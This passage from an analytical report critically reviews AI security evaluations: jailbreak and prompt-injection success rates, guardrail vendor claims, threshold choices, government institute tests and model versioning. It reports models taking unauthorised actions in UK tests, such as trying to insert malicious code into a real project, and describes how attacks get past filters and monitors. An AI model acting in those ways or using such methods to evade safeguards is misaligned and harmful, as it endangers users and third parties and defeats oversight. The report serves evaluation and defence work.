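| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

The models rank very differently on single prompts than in conversations. Nova 2 Lite was among the four worst on single prompts but the best in conversations. A buyer who looked only at single prompts would have seen almost no difference between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, but in conversations, attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Opus 4.5.

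The number of turns may not be the only cause of the difference. The two tests appear to have used different harmful requests, so Nova 2 Lite may have done better in conversations because it handles the subjects in that test well. Using the same requests in both tests would separate the two effects.

The conversation figures are success rates per attack, and each conversation contained about five attacks, so the share of conversations in which at least one attack worked could be higher. Each model faced about 466 of these attacks. For rates near 12%, that gives a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, and more if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. Six models had rates between 11.16% and 13.53%, too close for a buyer to rank them.

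Cisco tested base models, without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product. Conley and Chang also used Cisco's existing record of which attacks had succeeded and did not recheck it, so any mistakes by the original judges remain in the results. Even without added safeguards, settings made a large difference. Turning on reasoning halved the success rate of attacks on Grok in conversations, but it had made Opus 4.8 easier to attack in Anthropic's browser test.

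Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, so it benefits if every model looks weak. That is a reason for caution about the overall level of the rates, but it gives Cisco little reason to favour one model over another. SC Media quotes Cisco's conclusion that if no base model withstands repeated attempts, "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", to measures such as guardrails and monitoring. The study did not test any of these measures, so it doesn't establish that they would help.

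Cisco's partnerships might give it a reason to favour some AI developers. Its paper *Shields up* describes work with Anthropic on a restricted model, Mythos Preview, and access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic's models did well in both of Cisco's tests, but an Amazon model did best in the conversation test, so the results show no obvious favouritism.

### The dispute over guardrail products

Schulhoff argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that guardrail products, which are meant to protect models that are weak on their own, do not work. He runs HackAPrompt, a series of prompt injection competitions, and co-wrote Nasr and colleagues' study of twelve defences.

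Schulhoff describes a typical sale, though he admits his account is partly speculation. A security company runs an automated attack tool against the customer's model. The tool always finds failures, because every current model has them. The company then offers a guardrail that supposedly catches almost every attack. The evidence for the guardrail usually comes from a fixed set of prompts that people wrote to attack other models.

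The laboratory experiments bear out his criticism of such tests. His next argument, that nobody could test enough prompts to support a claim to catch 99% because the number of possible prompts has a million zeroes, is weaker. A few hundred randomly chosen prompts can give a good estimate of a rate however many prompts exist, just as a pollster doesn't need to question everyone in a country. But that estimate may not hold for real attacks, because attackers don't choose prompts at random.

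Schulhoff also says guardrails don't discourage attackers, because participants in his competitions kept going until they got through. But those participants were competing, and a criminal with easier targets elsewhere might give up sooner. In the study he co-wrote, adding MELON to one model made successful submissions much rarer.

Schulhoff thinks most companies don't need a guardrail. If a chatbot has no access to tools or private data, a user who tricks it into writing something harmful could usually have got the same text from another model. He thinks the danger lies in agents that can, for example, both read and send email. For these he recommends limiting permissions and isolating any code the agent runs. He accepts that monitoring is useful and that a guardrail for one specific behaviour might be too. Schulhoff sells courses, a certification exam and private red-teaming, so he also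 gains when companies rely on expertise instead of products.

Some vendors concede much of this. Ismail Pelaseyed (2026), a co-founder of Superagent, calls most guardrails "security theater" but blames the way companies build them. He considers them generic and static, and says they ignore what a particular agent does. Before Schulhoff's essay, Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Guardrail Trap* (2025) warned that relying on guardrails alone creates a false sense of security. The warning also suits Palo Alto Networks' business, since it sells a wider range of AI security products.

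The strongest argument for guardrails is therefore that they are one layer of defense among several. Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails* takes this view and recommends testing them in real applications against motivated attackers. A guardrail that eventually fails against a determined attacker, as Schulhoff expects, could still be worth buying if it stops most other attackers. But a vendor who makes this argument can no longer claim to stop nearly every attack.

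Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* reports that several customers came to the company after seeing a large gap between a vendor's claimed detection rate and its performance against realistic attackers. Mindgard sells security services to such customers, and outsiders cannot check its account because it doesn't name the ones involved.

### Academic comparisons of guardrails

University researchers have less to gain from a particular result. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models, from companies including Meta, Google and Nvidia, on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of them correctly. It scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% on new ones. These figures imply that about nine in ten of the prompts were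 public, so the overall score mostly measures performance on prompts that the model's developers could have used in training.

All ten guardrails did worse on the new prompts than on the public ones. Young suspects that the guardrails had been trained on the public prompts, though the new ones may also have been harder. On some prompts, two of the guardrails generated harmful content instead of blocking it.

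No product is best at everything, and an average score can put a fast filter that uses little memory ahead of one that stops more attacks. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* ranks guardrails by the average of five scores, which cover delay, memory use and false alarms as well as resistance to attack. Meta's Prompt-Guard came first, although the researchers saw possible gaps in its ability to detect attacks.

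Commercial services are harder to compare because they report danger in different ways. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, covers four of them. OpenAI's service returns a continuous score from 0 to 1, Microsoft's a whole number from 0 to 7, Google's Model Armor a whole number from 0 to 3, and Lakera Guard one of five verbal levels. *SEA-SafeguardBench* converts these to a scale from 0 to 1 with roughly even steps. However, one step on Google's scale may not represent the same increase in danger as the next, and a service with four levels may have no setting that produces the false-alarm rate at which a tester wants to compare services.

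### How the choice of threshold flatters a product

Most detectors give each input a score and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest inputs, so a vendor can truthfully report many different results for the same detector. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) report two results for their own product, Gate, on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. At one threshold, Gate caught 95.4% of attacks and wrongly blocked 1.0% of honest prompts. At a lower threshold, it caught 98.9% and wrongly blocked 4.2%.

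A vendor can also choose the threshold after seeing the test scores. Suppose a company runs its detector on 100 honest emails and sets the threshold just above the highest score among them. It can then report no false alarms. If the next honest email comes from the same source, each of the 101 emails is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new one exceeds the other 100 is

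$$\frac{1}{101}\approx 1\%.$$

The company reports a false-alarm rate of zero, but a customer who receives 10,000 honest emails a day should expect about 99 false alarms a day. This problem is worst in small tests. With 10,000 test emails instead of 100, the expected rate would be only about 0.01%.

Changing a detector's threshold can have a large effect on its published score. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a detector whose score on a benchmark of 50 prompts rose from about 0.77 to 0.92 when its designers moved the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 without changing the detector itself. The designers warn against choosing a threshold on the final test data and recommend using a separate set.

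*PIDS-Bench* (2026) follows this practice for the detectors its researchers trained. They choose each threshold on one set of prompts, then keep it fixed for the test. They still do not compare detection rates between groups of detectors whose thresholds were set by different procedures, because a difference might reflect the thresholds rather than the detectors.

Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by measuring how well a detector ranks attacks above honest prompts. But *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that some detectors did reasonably well on such overall measures but poorly when limited to very few false alarms. A company that screens thousands of honest messages a day needs a strict limit on false alarms, so the detection rate at that limit matters more than the overall ranking.

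### Vendors that test their rivals

Goehausen and Sousa are unusually open about these problems, but their comparison with a competing product, Lakera Guard, still favours their own product, Gate. They took Lakera's results from other researchers' papers and, where possible, adjusted Gate's threshold on each benchmark to match Lakera's false-alarm rate. Matching the rates makes the comparison fairer, but they chose each new threshold using the same prompts they then used to score Gate. They call this "double-dipping" and say it slightly overstates Gate's performance.

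Gate's training may have helped it more. Goehausen and Sousa split the combined benchmarks into five parts and tested Gate on each part after training it on the other four, so Gate had trained on prompts from the same collections as the test prompts. They treat other vendors' self-reported scores as upper limits because those products may have been trained on the benchmark data, and the same caution applies to Gate. When they instead left whole collections out of training, Gate did much worse than average on one with an unusual role-playing structure.

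Their discussion of Lakera's advertising is more useful to buyers. Lakera has advertised a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1% to 0.2%. According to Goehausen and Sousa, that figure comes from Lakera's internal benchmark, with the product tuned for each customer. Other researchers found much higher rates on most of the public benchmarks where they measured them:

| Benchmark | Lakera Guard's false-alarm rate |
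|---|---|
| deepset | 0.7% |
| NotInject | 12.4% |
| WildGuard, honest prompts | 17.4% |
| ILION-Bench | 29.5% |

All these figures could be correct. NotInject, for example, is designed to provoke false alarms, so a product should do worse on it than on ordinary messages. A buyer still needs a figure measured on its own messages, with the product configured as the buyer would use it.

Other vendors also compare themselves with competitors. In *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), Kumar, Birur and colleagues, who all work at Enkrypt AI, tested one of the company's guardrails alongside others from Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Guardrails AI. They found that stronger security often made products less usable. Adversa AI rates more than 100 agents in *AIRQ* (2026), which it calls the first independent rating of its kind. Adversa may be independent of the companies it rates, but it sells AI security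 and benefits if those companies' customers worry.

A rival has good reason to look hard for failures and publish them, and a reader who can repeat a failure doesn't have to trust the person who found it. Rankings require more trust in the tester because they depend on which benchmarks it chose, how it configured each product and where it set the thresholds. A rival can bias all of these choices without reporting any false numbers.

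### A test plan on public record

A testing laboratory that sells no guardrail avoids some of these conflicts. SecureIQLab, based in Texas, submitted its plan for testing guardrails to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which sets standards for fair and open tests of security software. SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) said that vendors' claims had until then rested on self-reported testing. That overlooks the academic comparisons of 2025, though few covered commercial products.

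SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists 18 products under consideration, including Lakera, Google's Model Armor and Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS. SecureIQLab chose them from market leaders, challengers noticed by industry analysts, and newcomers. If a vendor does not volunteer, SecureIQLab can buy the product. It tests each product with the vendor's recommended default settings so that vendors cannot tune their products for the test. Customers who pay for tuning may get better results.

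The plan has 32 scenarios. In 24 of them SecureIQLab attacks the product or checks for leaks and harmful output, and in the other eight it sends legitimate material that resembles an attack, such as a security training document that discusses jailbreaks. For each attack, the score depends on whether the product blocks it and whether it records the event:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocked and recorded | 100% |
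| Blocked, not recorded | 75% |
| Recorded, not blocked | 25% |
| Neither | 0% |

Records help a security team investigate, so it is reasonable to reward them. But the combined score does not show how many attacks got through. If all attacks count equally, a product that blocks every attack and records none scores 75%. So does one that blocks and records two thirds of them and only records the rest:

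$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 100\%+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 25\%=75\%.$$

A buyer whose main concern is stolen data would much prefer the first product, and needs the separate counts to identify it.

SecureIQLab describes the test as non-commissioned and says it funds the work itself. Vendors cannot pay for a better score, but they can buy the right to use their results in marketing. Vendors with good scores are more likely to want that right, so the laboratory has some incentive to give good scores. AMTSO's rules allow a laboratory to charge for taking part but require it to disclose how it funded the test.

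Vendors see preliminary results and have two weeks to dispute them with evidence. SecureIQLab has the final decision, and retests if it accepts that it configured a product wrongly. This protects vendors from mistakes that lower their scores, but a vendor has no reason to report a mistake in its own favour, and competitors cannot spot one because they see only their own results at that stage. Disputes are therefore more likely to raise scores than to lower them.

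A vendor can ask to withdraw only if its product is outside the test's scope or not yet generally available, or if publishing the results would not serve the public interest. The last reason is vague, and SecureIQLab decides whether it applies. Vendors can ask until the dispute period ends, so they can do so after seeing their scores. If a vendor withdraws, the final report still lists its product as "Tested, not published", or as "Participant, not tested" if the vendor withdrew before the product was set up. Readers can see that a result is missing, which they usually can't when a vendor suppresses a test it commissioned.

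The plan reveals less about how strong the attacks will be. It combines automated scripts with manual attacks by red-teamers, but the scenarios are set in advance, and readers have to contact SecureIQLab for their details. SecureIQLab (2026) says its testing platform generates and adapts scenarios as it runs. If the attacks adapt to each product, the test will be harder to pass, but the products will no longer face identical attacks.

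The timetable called for testing from May and publication on July 20, 2026. AMTSO's entry for the test, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), lists the same publication date. SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP Solutions Near Ceiling on Legacy Attacks* reports related results for 12 cloud services that protect websites and APIs. Nine scored 100% for stopping prompt injection, and the lowest scored 35%. The test clearly identified weak products, but given how often adaptive attackers break filters, nine perfect scores probably mean that the attacks were too easy to tell the better ones apart.

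AMTSO compliance doesn't settle that question. When SecureIQLab (2026) published an earlier test of cloud firewalls, AMTSO's chief operating officer, John Hawes, said that the standard is meant to show whether a laboratory applied its method equally to every product. A test can do that and still be easy for all of them. The firewalls averaged 94.3% for compliance with regulations and policies, but 48.7% against advanced techniques for evading detection.

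### What a flaw report proves

Some outsiders look for a single failure in a product that people already use. In mid-2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. According to SecureIQLab's announcement of its test platform, the attack extracted company data without any action by the user. EchoLeak has an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so customers and researchers can refer to the flaw by the same number.

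An outsider's report of a working attack refutes a claim that attackers cannot trick the product. Rehberger's 2026 attack, for example, refuted the broadest claims about Claude Code. Such a report gives no attack success rate, because nobody counts the researcher's failed attempts before the one that worked. It also doesn't show how many customers were exposed, or whether a criminal had found the flaw first.

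A vendor's statement that it has fixed a flaw also does not prove that the flaw is gone. Schulhoff describes a flaw in Comet, the web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Twice, researchers reported the flaw, the company said it had fixed it, and the researchers found that it was still there. Schulhoff concludes that such flaws cannot be fixed without removing many of the browser's features. One product's history cannot establish that, but it shows why someone other than the vendor should repeat an attack after a fix.

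A lack of reported flaws is much weaker evidence that a platform is secure than a reported flaw is that it isn't. Researchers may not have looked, or may have kept quiet for fear of legal action. They often tell the vendor privately and wait for a fix before publishing, as SecureIQLab promises to do with any flaws it finds. Attackers who find a flaw have a strong incentive to keep it secret.

Counting reports can even make the safer product look worse. Suppose that an obscure product has ten serious flaws, and each has a 4% chance that someone will find and publish it within a year. The chance of no reports at all is

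$$0.96^{10}\approx 66\%.$$

A popular product has only two such flaws, but so many researchers study it that each flaw has an 80% chance of being published. The chance of no reports is $0.2^2$, or 4%. The obscure product will probably have no published flaws, while the popular one will almost certainly have at least one. A buyer can learn more from how a vendor responds to reports, including whether it lets the researcher test the fix.

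### Testing assistants with planted web pages

Planted web pages can mislead an assistant even without a flaw of this kind, as Germain showed with his invented hot-dog championship. One invented claim is enough to show that the problem exists but not to compare products, because an assistant that repeats 30% of planted claims would still pass a one-claim test 70% of the time.

The subject also made the trick easier, because no other website had a reason to discuss a championship that never took place. A false claim about a popular phone would have to compete with thousands of genuine reviews, and Germain's result doesn't show how often such a claim would succeed.

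To measure how often assistants repeat planted claims, an auditor would need to publish many invented but harmless ones, on subjects with few existing pages and on subjects with many. The auditor would ask each assistant the same questions before and after publishing the pages, because assistants sometimes make false statements even without planted pages. If an assistant repeated 15 of 50 claims, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 13 percentage points. A test of that size could distinguish an assistant that usually repeats planted claims from one that rarely does, but not two assistants with similar rates.

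Guardrail products face the same problem when someone plants false information in a company's own files. SecureIQLab's plan includes such a scenario, in which a document contains misinformation meant to distort a business decision. A guardrail can check who added the document and whether it contradicts other files. If an authorised employee added it and no other file covers its subject, the guardrail has little basis for rejecting it.

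## Tests by government institutes

Outsiders usually can't test a product until it goes on sale, and then have to work out for themselves how its safeguards operate. Two government bodies often get better access. UK AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. CAISI, its American counterpart, is part of NIST and is the US government's main contact for AI companies on testing.

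### What the institutes can see

In late 2024, UK AISI published the results of joint British and American pre-deployment tests of two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Vendors can fix flaws found at that stage before customers are exposed to them.

The institutes can also learn how a safeguard works. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. The testers could read the reasoning of the AI monitors that screen conversations, which can show why a monitor missed an attack. OpenAI also switched off some protections during testing so the testers could attack one layer at a time. When an outer filter stops every attack, a test of the whole product can't show whether the inner filter works.

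When testers switch layers off, the results describe a product that no customer uses, and the test itself can do harm. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports on cyber tests in which UK AISI had disabled the misuse filters and given the models internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, models took actions outside the limits of the test. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

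### Hours to a universal jailbreak

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. The jailbroken systems answered forbidden requests about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

No system had withstood the attacks, but some took much longer to break than others. UK AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the older system in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. UK AISI credits improvements like this to extra layers of protection, such as real-time monitoring, and to companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

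The table adds times from two other accounts. Xander Davies of UK AISI presented the institute's findings in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). The test of GPT-5.5 took place in the spring of 2026.

| System | Forbidden requests | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Older system in UK AISI's comparison | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Newer system in UK AISI's comparison | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
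| Unnamed, from Davies's talk | Biological misuse | 5 hours |
| Unnamed, from Davies's talk | Other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber attacks | 6 hours |

Vendors put much of their effort into preventing biological misuse, so a model that takes a long time to jailbreak on that subject may be much less resistant on others. UK AISI found that the same model could be much easier to break on other subjects, and that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can disable its external filters and cheaply remove its trained refusals, and the developer can't patch copies already downloaded.

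More capable models were not reliably more robust. Using attacks from the 2025 Gray Swan contest, UK AISI found that a model's score on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack ($R^2 = 0.097$). A vendor therefore needs evidence beyond a new model's greater intelligence to show that it is safer.

### What expert hours measure

Expert hours measure how much work it takes to develop an attack, whereas an attack success rate measures how often attempts work. Suppose that one jailbreak attempt in 500 works on each of two products. On one product the successes are unrelated accidents, and on the other they all come from a single method that works on almost any request. An attacker who finds that method after seven hours of work might then succeed close to 100% of the time until the vendor blocks it.

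The time an attack takes to develop depends on the attacker as well as the product. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. Knowledge of the safeguards also helps, and OpenAI says UK AISI's team used insights into the design of OpenAI's system to create attacks. A criminal without that knowledge might need more time, but one who finds a working attack on a public forum might need only a few minutes.

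New tools can shorten the time it takes to jailbreak a product even if the product stays the same. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A time measured before such a tool existed could overstate the work an attacker needs to do today.

UK AISI's comparison of the two systems measures how often the model complied, which the institute cautions does not show whether the answers were accurate or usable by a novice. A vendor's bounty might define success more strictly, such as by requiring detailed answers to every question, so its hours can't be compared directly with UK AISI's.

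Luck also plays a part, because a time to first success comes from a single search. Suppose experts find universal jailbreaks of two equally robust systems at the same steady average rate $\lambda$. If the search on the older system takes $t$ hours, the chance that the search on the newer one takes at least $r$ times as long is $e^{-\lambda rt}$. Averaging over all possible values of $t$ gives

$$\int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda t}e^{-\lambda rt}\,dt=\frac{1}{1+r}.$$

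For $r = 40$, the chance is 2.4%, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap between 10 minutes and seven hours. Luck is more likely than that figure suggests, because UK AISI chose this pair of systems as an example of progress. But the older system fell to a public attack and the newer one did not, which is further evidence of a real difference. If one system takes five hours and another takes seven, $r$ is 1.4 and the chance is 42%, so a buyer should not prefer the second system on that evidence.

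### CAISI's hijacking experiment

CAISI has done more work on agents. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests of indirect prompt injection (which CAISI calls agent hijacking) on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model had been one of the best at resisting the standard attacks in AgentDojo.

Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI developed new attacks against this model using a random sample of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then tested the attacks on tasks they had set aside. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in simulations of banking, travel and workplace chat, which the team had not designed them for.

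This was nine months before Nasr and colleagues reported similar failures in twelve defences. The testers had no stake in any of the products. The experiment does not show how later Claude models would perform, because Anthropic has trained them to resist prompt injections.

CAISI also measured five harmful actions separately, including running a malicious program and sending a stranger the user's login code. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, with large differences between actions. The average gives a harmless email the same weight as the theft of a user's files, so CAISI recommends looking at each action's results. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%, well below the near-certain success expected if the attempts were independent.

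### Comparisons with Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, most of which measured ability or cost. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than agents built on the leading American models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

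The jailbreak result is easier to interpret because NIST's announcement gives both rates. A ratio of 12 could mean 60% against 5% or 6% against 0.5%, and a buyer might accept only the second risk. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives jailbreak rates of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. These figures probably come from a different set of requests, since NIST's 94% for DeepSeek is below that range, but the gap is just as wide.

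TechRepublic also reports that CAISI ran the models on its own computers instead of using the vendors' services. That can be true only of the open-weight models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release GPT-5 or Opus 4 for download. The DeepSeek results therefore apply to a company that downloads the model and adds no protection. A business that uses DeepSeek through a service with its own filters might get different results.

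CAISI was more explicit about this difference in July 2026, when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the American models in its security tests, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had the same safeguards as the public versions. CAISI tested the Chinese models without added safeguards, to match what a customer would get by hosting them. The comparison is fair for that customer, but it can't show which developer trained the more robust model.

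The test used 31 public hijacking attacks, planted in emails, calendar events and documents, to try to trigger four harmful actions. CAISI picked the most successful attack for each model and situation on one set of scenarios, then measured it on another, so the selection did not inflate the success rates. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated attacker that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. The adaptive test showed a weakness that the public attacks had not exposed. But it covered only one harmful action and one place to plant the attack, with five runs per model, which is too little to support a general ranking.

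GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing working attack software without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. A vendor that tested only the 30 openly malicious requests could have published a much more favorable result.

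### Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic

UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 produced its most specific public result on a named product. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including those where the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a problem with the configuration UK AISI received kept it from confirming that the final version worked. The six hours in the table, reported by The Decoder, therefore apply to a version that OpenAI has since changed, and there is no public government result for the updated one.

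The safeguard studies that UK AISI had listed by November 23 report no comparable expert time for GPT-6 Astra or the Claude models of 2026. This gap is especially important for Astra, which OpenAI classes as its first model with Critical cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find previously unknown security flaws. A jailbreak could therefore do more damage than on earlier models.

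UK AISI published a test of Astra in September. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The test measured what the model did when nobody was trying to manipulate it, so the result can't confirm or refute a claim that it resists manipulation.

Much of the institutes' other work measures what models can do. For example, UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI estimated that American models led Chinese ones by roughly eight months in overall capability. A vendor could truthfully advertise that a government institute had evaluated its model even if the institute had never attacked the safeguards.

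### How independent the institutes are

The vendors do not pay the institutes as clients, so the institutes have one less reason to produce results that please them. But the vendors can withhold access. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's work with both institutes as voluntary. An institute that relies on a company for early access has a reason to stay on good terms with it, although UK AISI's claim to have broken every system shows it is willing to publish unwelcome findings. CAISI doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, since it can download them.

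The institutes usually develop their own attacks, but the vendor can still influence the test. For example, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that UK AISI used on GPT-5.5. This is a sensible way to check whether a safeguard blocks what OpenAI intended, but it leaves out any harmful request that OpenAI did not think to forbid.

UK AISI's 2025 findings also leave out most of what a buyer would need to choose a product. The institute says it wants to show general trends, not rank models or developers. It does not name the two systems in its comparison, so a buyer cannot find out which product took 10 minutes to break and which took seven hours. It also withholds details of high-risk tests to prevent misuse. Even without names, the finding that every tested system had a universal jailbreak contradicts any claim that one of those systems could not be jailbroken.

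An institute with confidential access to a vendor's internal policies and unreleased safeguards can't publish everything it learns without helping attackers or revealing trade secrets. A buyer who relies on the institute's findings should therefore ask whether the vendor reviewed the text before publication, and whether it could remove anything other than confidential details.

Governments also have their own interests. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and NIST describes CAISI as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His statement was not a neutral summary of a security test. The UK government also presented its institute's findings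 favourably, saying that companies were making "huge strides" on safeguards, though it acknowledged that every system remained vulnerable.

CAISI's published results are more balanced than Lutnick's remarks. CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, and found it harder to hijack than other open-weight models. CAISI's findings on Chinese models are among the easiest to check, because anyone with enough computing power can download the same models and try public jailbreaks on them. CAISI has also released its improvements to AgentDojo, but the benchmark it used to test GLM-5.2 for hijacking is private. Outsiders cannot repeat UK AISI's tests in the same way, because those tests depend on confidential access and secret attacks.

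In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. By October 5, the pledges had led to talks over editorial control, which Reuters reported. UK AISI was unable to check the final repair to GPT-5.5. An evaluator permanently based inside OpenAI could have checked it, but customers would have learned the result only if the evaluator had been free to publish it.

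## What stops an outsider from repeating a vendor's test

Few outside testers will ever work inside OpenAI or Anthropic, so most have to repeat a vendor's test with what the vendor has published and the access that any customer can buy. The vendor may have changed the product since running the test, and its terms of service may prohibit outsiders from repeating it.

### What a repeat test needs

In the test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 720 runs with auto mode on. The table lists what an outsider would need in order to reproduce that result.

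| Ingredient | What is public | What an outsider would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software | Opus 5 at high reasoning effort, in version 2.1.205 of Claude Code | Assurance that the model on Anthropic's servers has not changed |
| System prompt and tools | Trajectory Labs built the browser tools | The tools and the agent's exact instructions |
| Safeguards | Auto mode was on | The same version of the probe and the classifier |
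| Attacks | 72 scenarios, first aimed at Opus 4.7 | The scenarios |
| Attacker's budget | Ten runs per scenario, with no changes after a failure | Nothing more |
| Success criteria | An irreversible action that could harm the user | The rules for borderline cases |

Vendors usually publish the settings and the number of attempts, but withhold the attacks and the details of their safeguards. They have good reasons to withhold the attacks, since criminals could use them and developers could train on them. The case for hiding safeguards is weaker, since Nasr and colleagues' search usually got past the MELON defence on one model even without a description of the defence. Secrecy can also stop readers from finding out whether a test was easy.

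### Names that stay the same while the system changes

If an outsider repeats a test and gets a different result, the first result may have been wrong or the two methods may have differed. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, add a third explanation, which is that the vendor changed the system and kept its name. They call a name $i$ stable over a set of circumstances $C$, such as a period of time or a group of users, if

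$$r(i,c)=s \quad \text{for every } c \in C,$$

where $r(i,c)$ is the configuration that answers a request made in circumstances $c$, and $s$ is a single fixed configuration. A configuration includes the model, its system prompt, its filters and the software that runs it. If the name isn't stable, nobody can tell from the name alone whether an old test result applies to the system they are using.

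In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with its users. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, and the model was called GPT-4o throughout. Anyone who tested the updated model would have published results for a version that was no longer in use. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to update its consumer services for security reasons or in the usual course of development. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice before changing the terms in ways that significantly harm users, but it makes no such promise about changes to a model.

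Ristea and Mavroudis also measured how often OpenAI's systems change. OpenAI attached a "system fingerprint" to some replies, a code that it described as identifying the configuration behind them. Between March and May 2026, the researchers collected 69,600 of these codes from six model names, using the same prompt, account and settings each time. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, including names with a date in them, which researchers often treat as fixed versions.

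The most stable name returned its most common code 18.8% of the time. If $p_j$ is the share of replies with code $j$, the chance that two randomly chosen replies have the same code is

$$\sum_j p_j^2 \le \max_j p_j,$$

so even for that name, two replies from the two months would match less than a fifth of the time.

A different code doesn't necessarily mean different behaviour. OpenAI has not published exactly what the codes represent, and a new one might reflect only a change of hardware, so the study doesn't estimate how often a model's robustness changes. It does show that outsiders could not use the codes to confirm they were testing the same system. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface.

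### The same model in a different state

Robustness can vary greatly even if the vendor changes nothing. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's "operational state", the condition that earlier text puts it in, affects its resistance to jailbreaks. They tested seven open-weight models with three known attack methods. For each model, they prepared the attacks with no special system prompt, then sent the same attacks after giving the model one of five personalities, such as conscientious or extraverted. None of the personality prompts mentioned safety.

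On Llama-2-7B, one attack method succeeded for one of 50 harmful requests (2%) in the default state and 29 (58%) with the conscientious personality. But another method's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% in the default state to 2% with one of the personalities.

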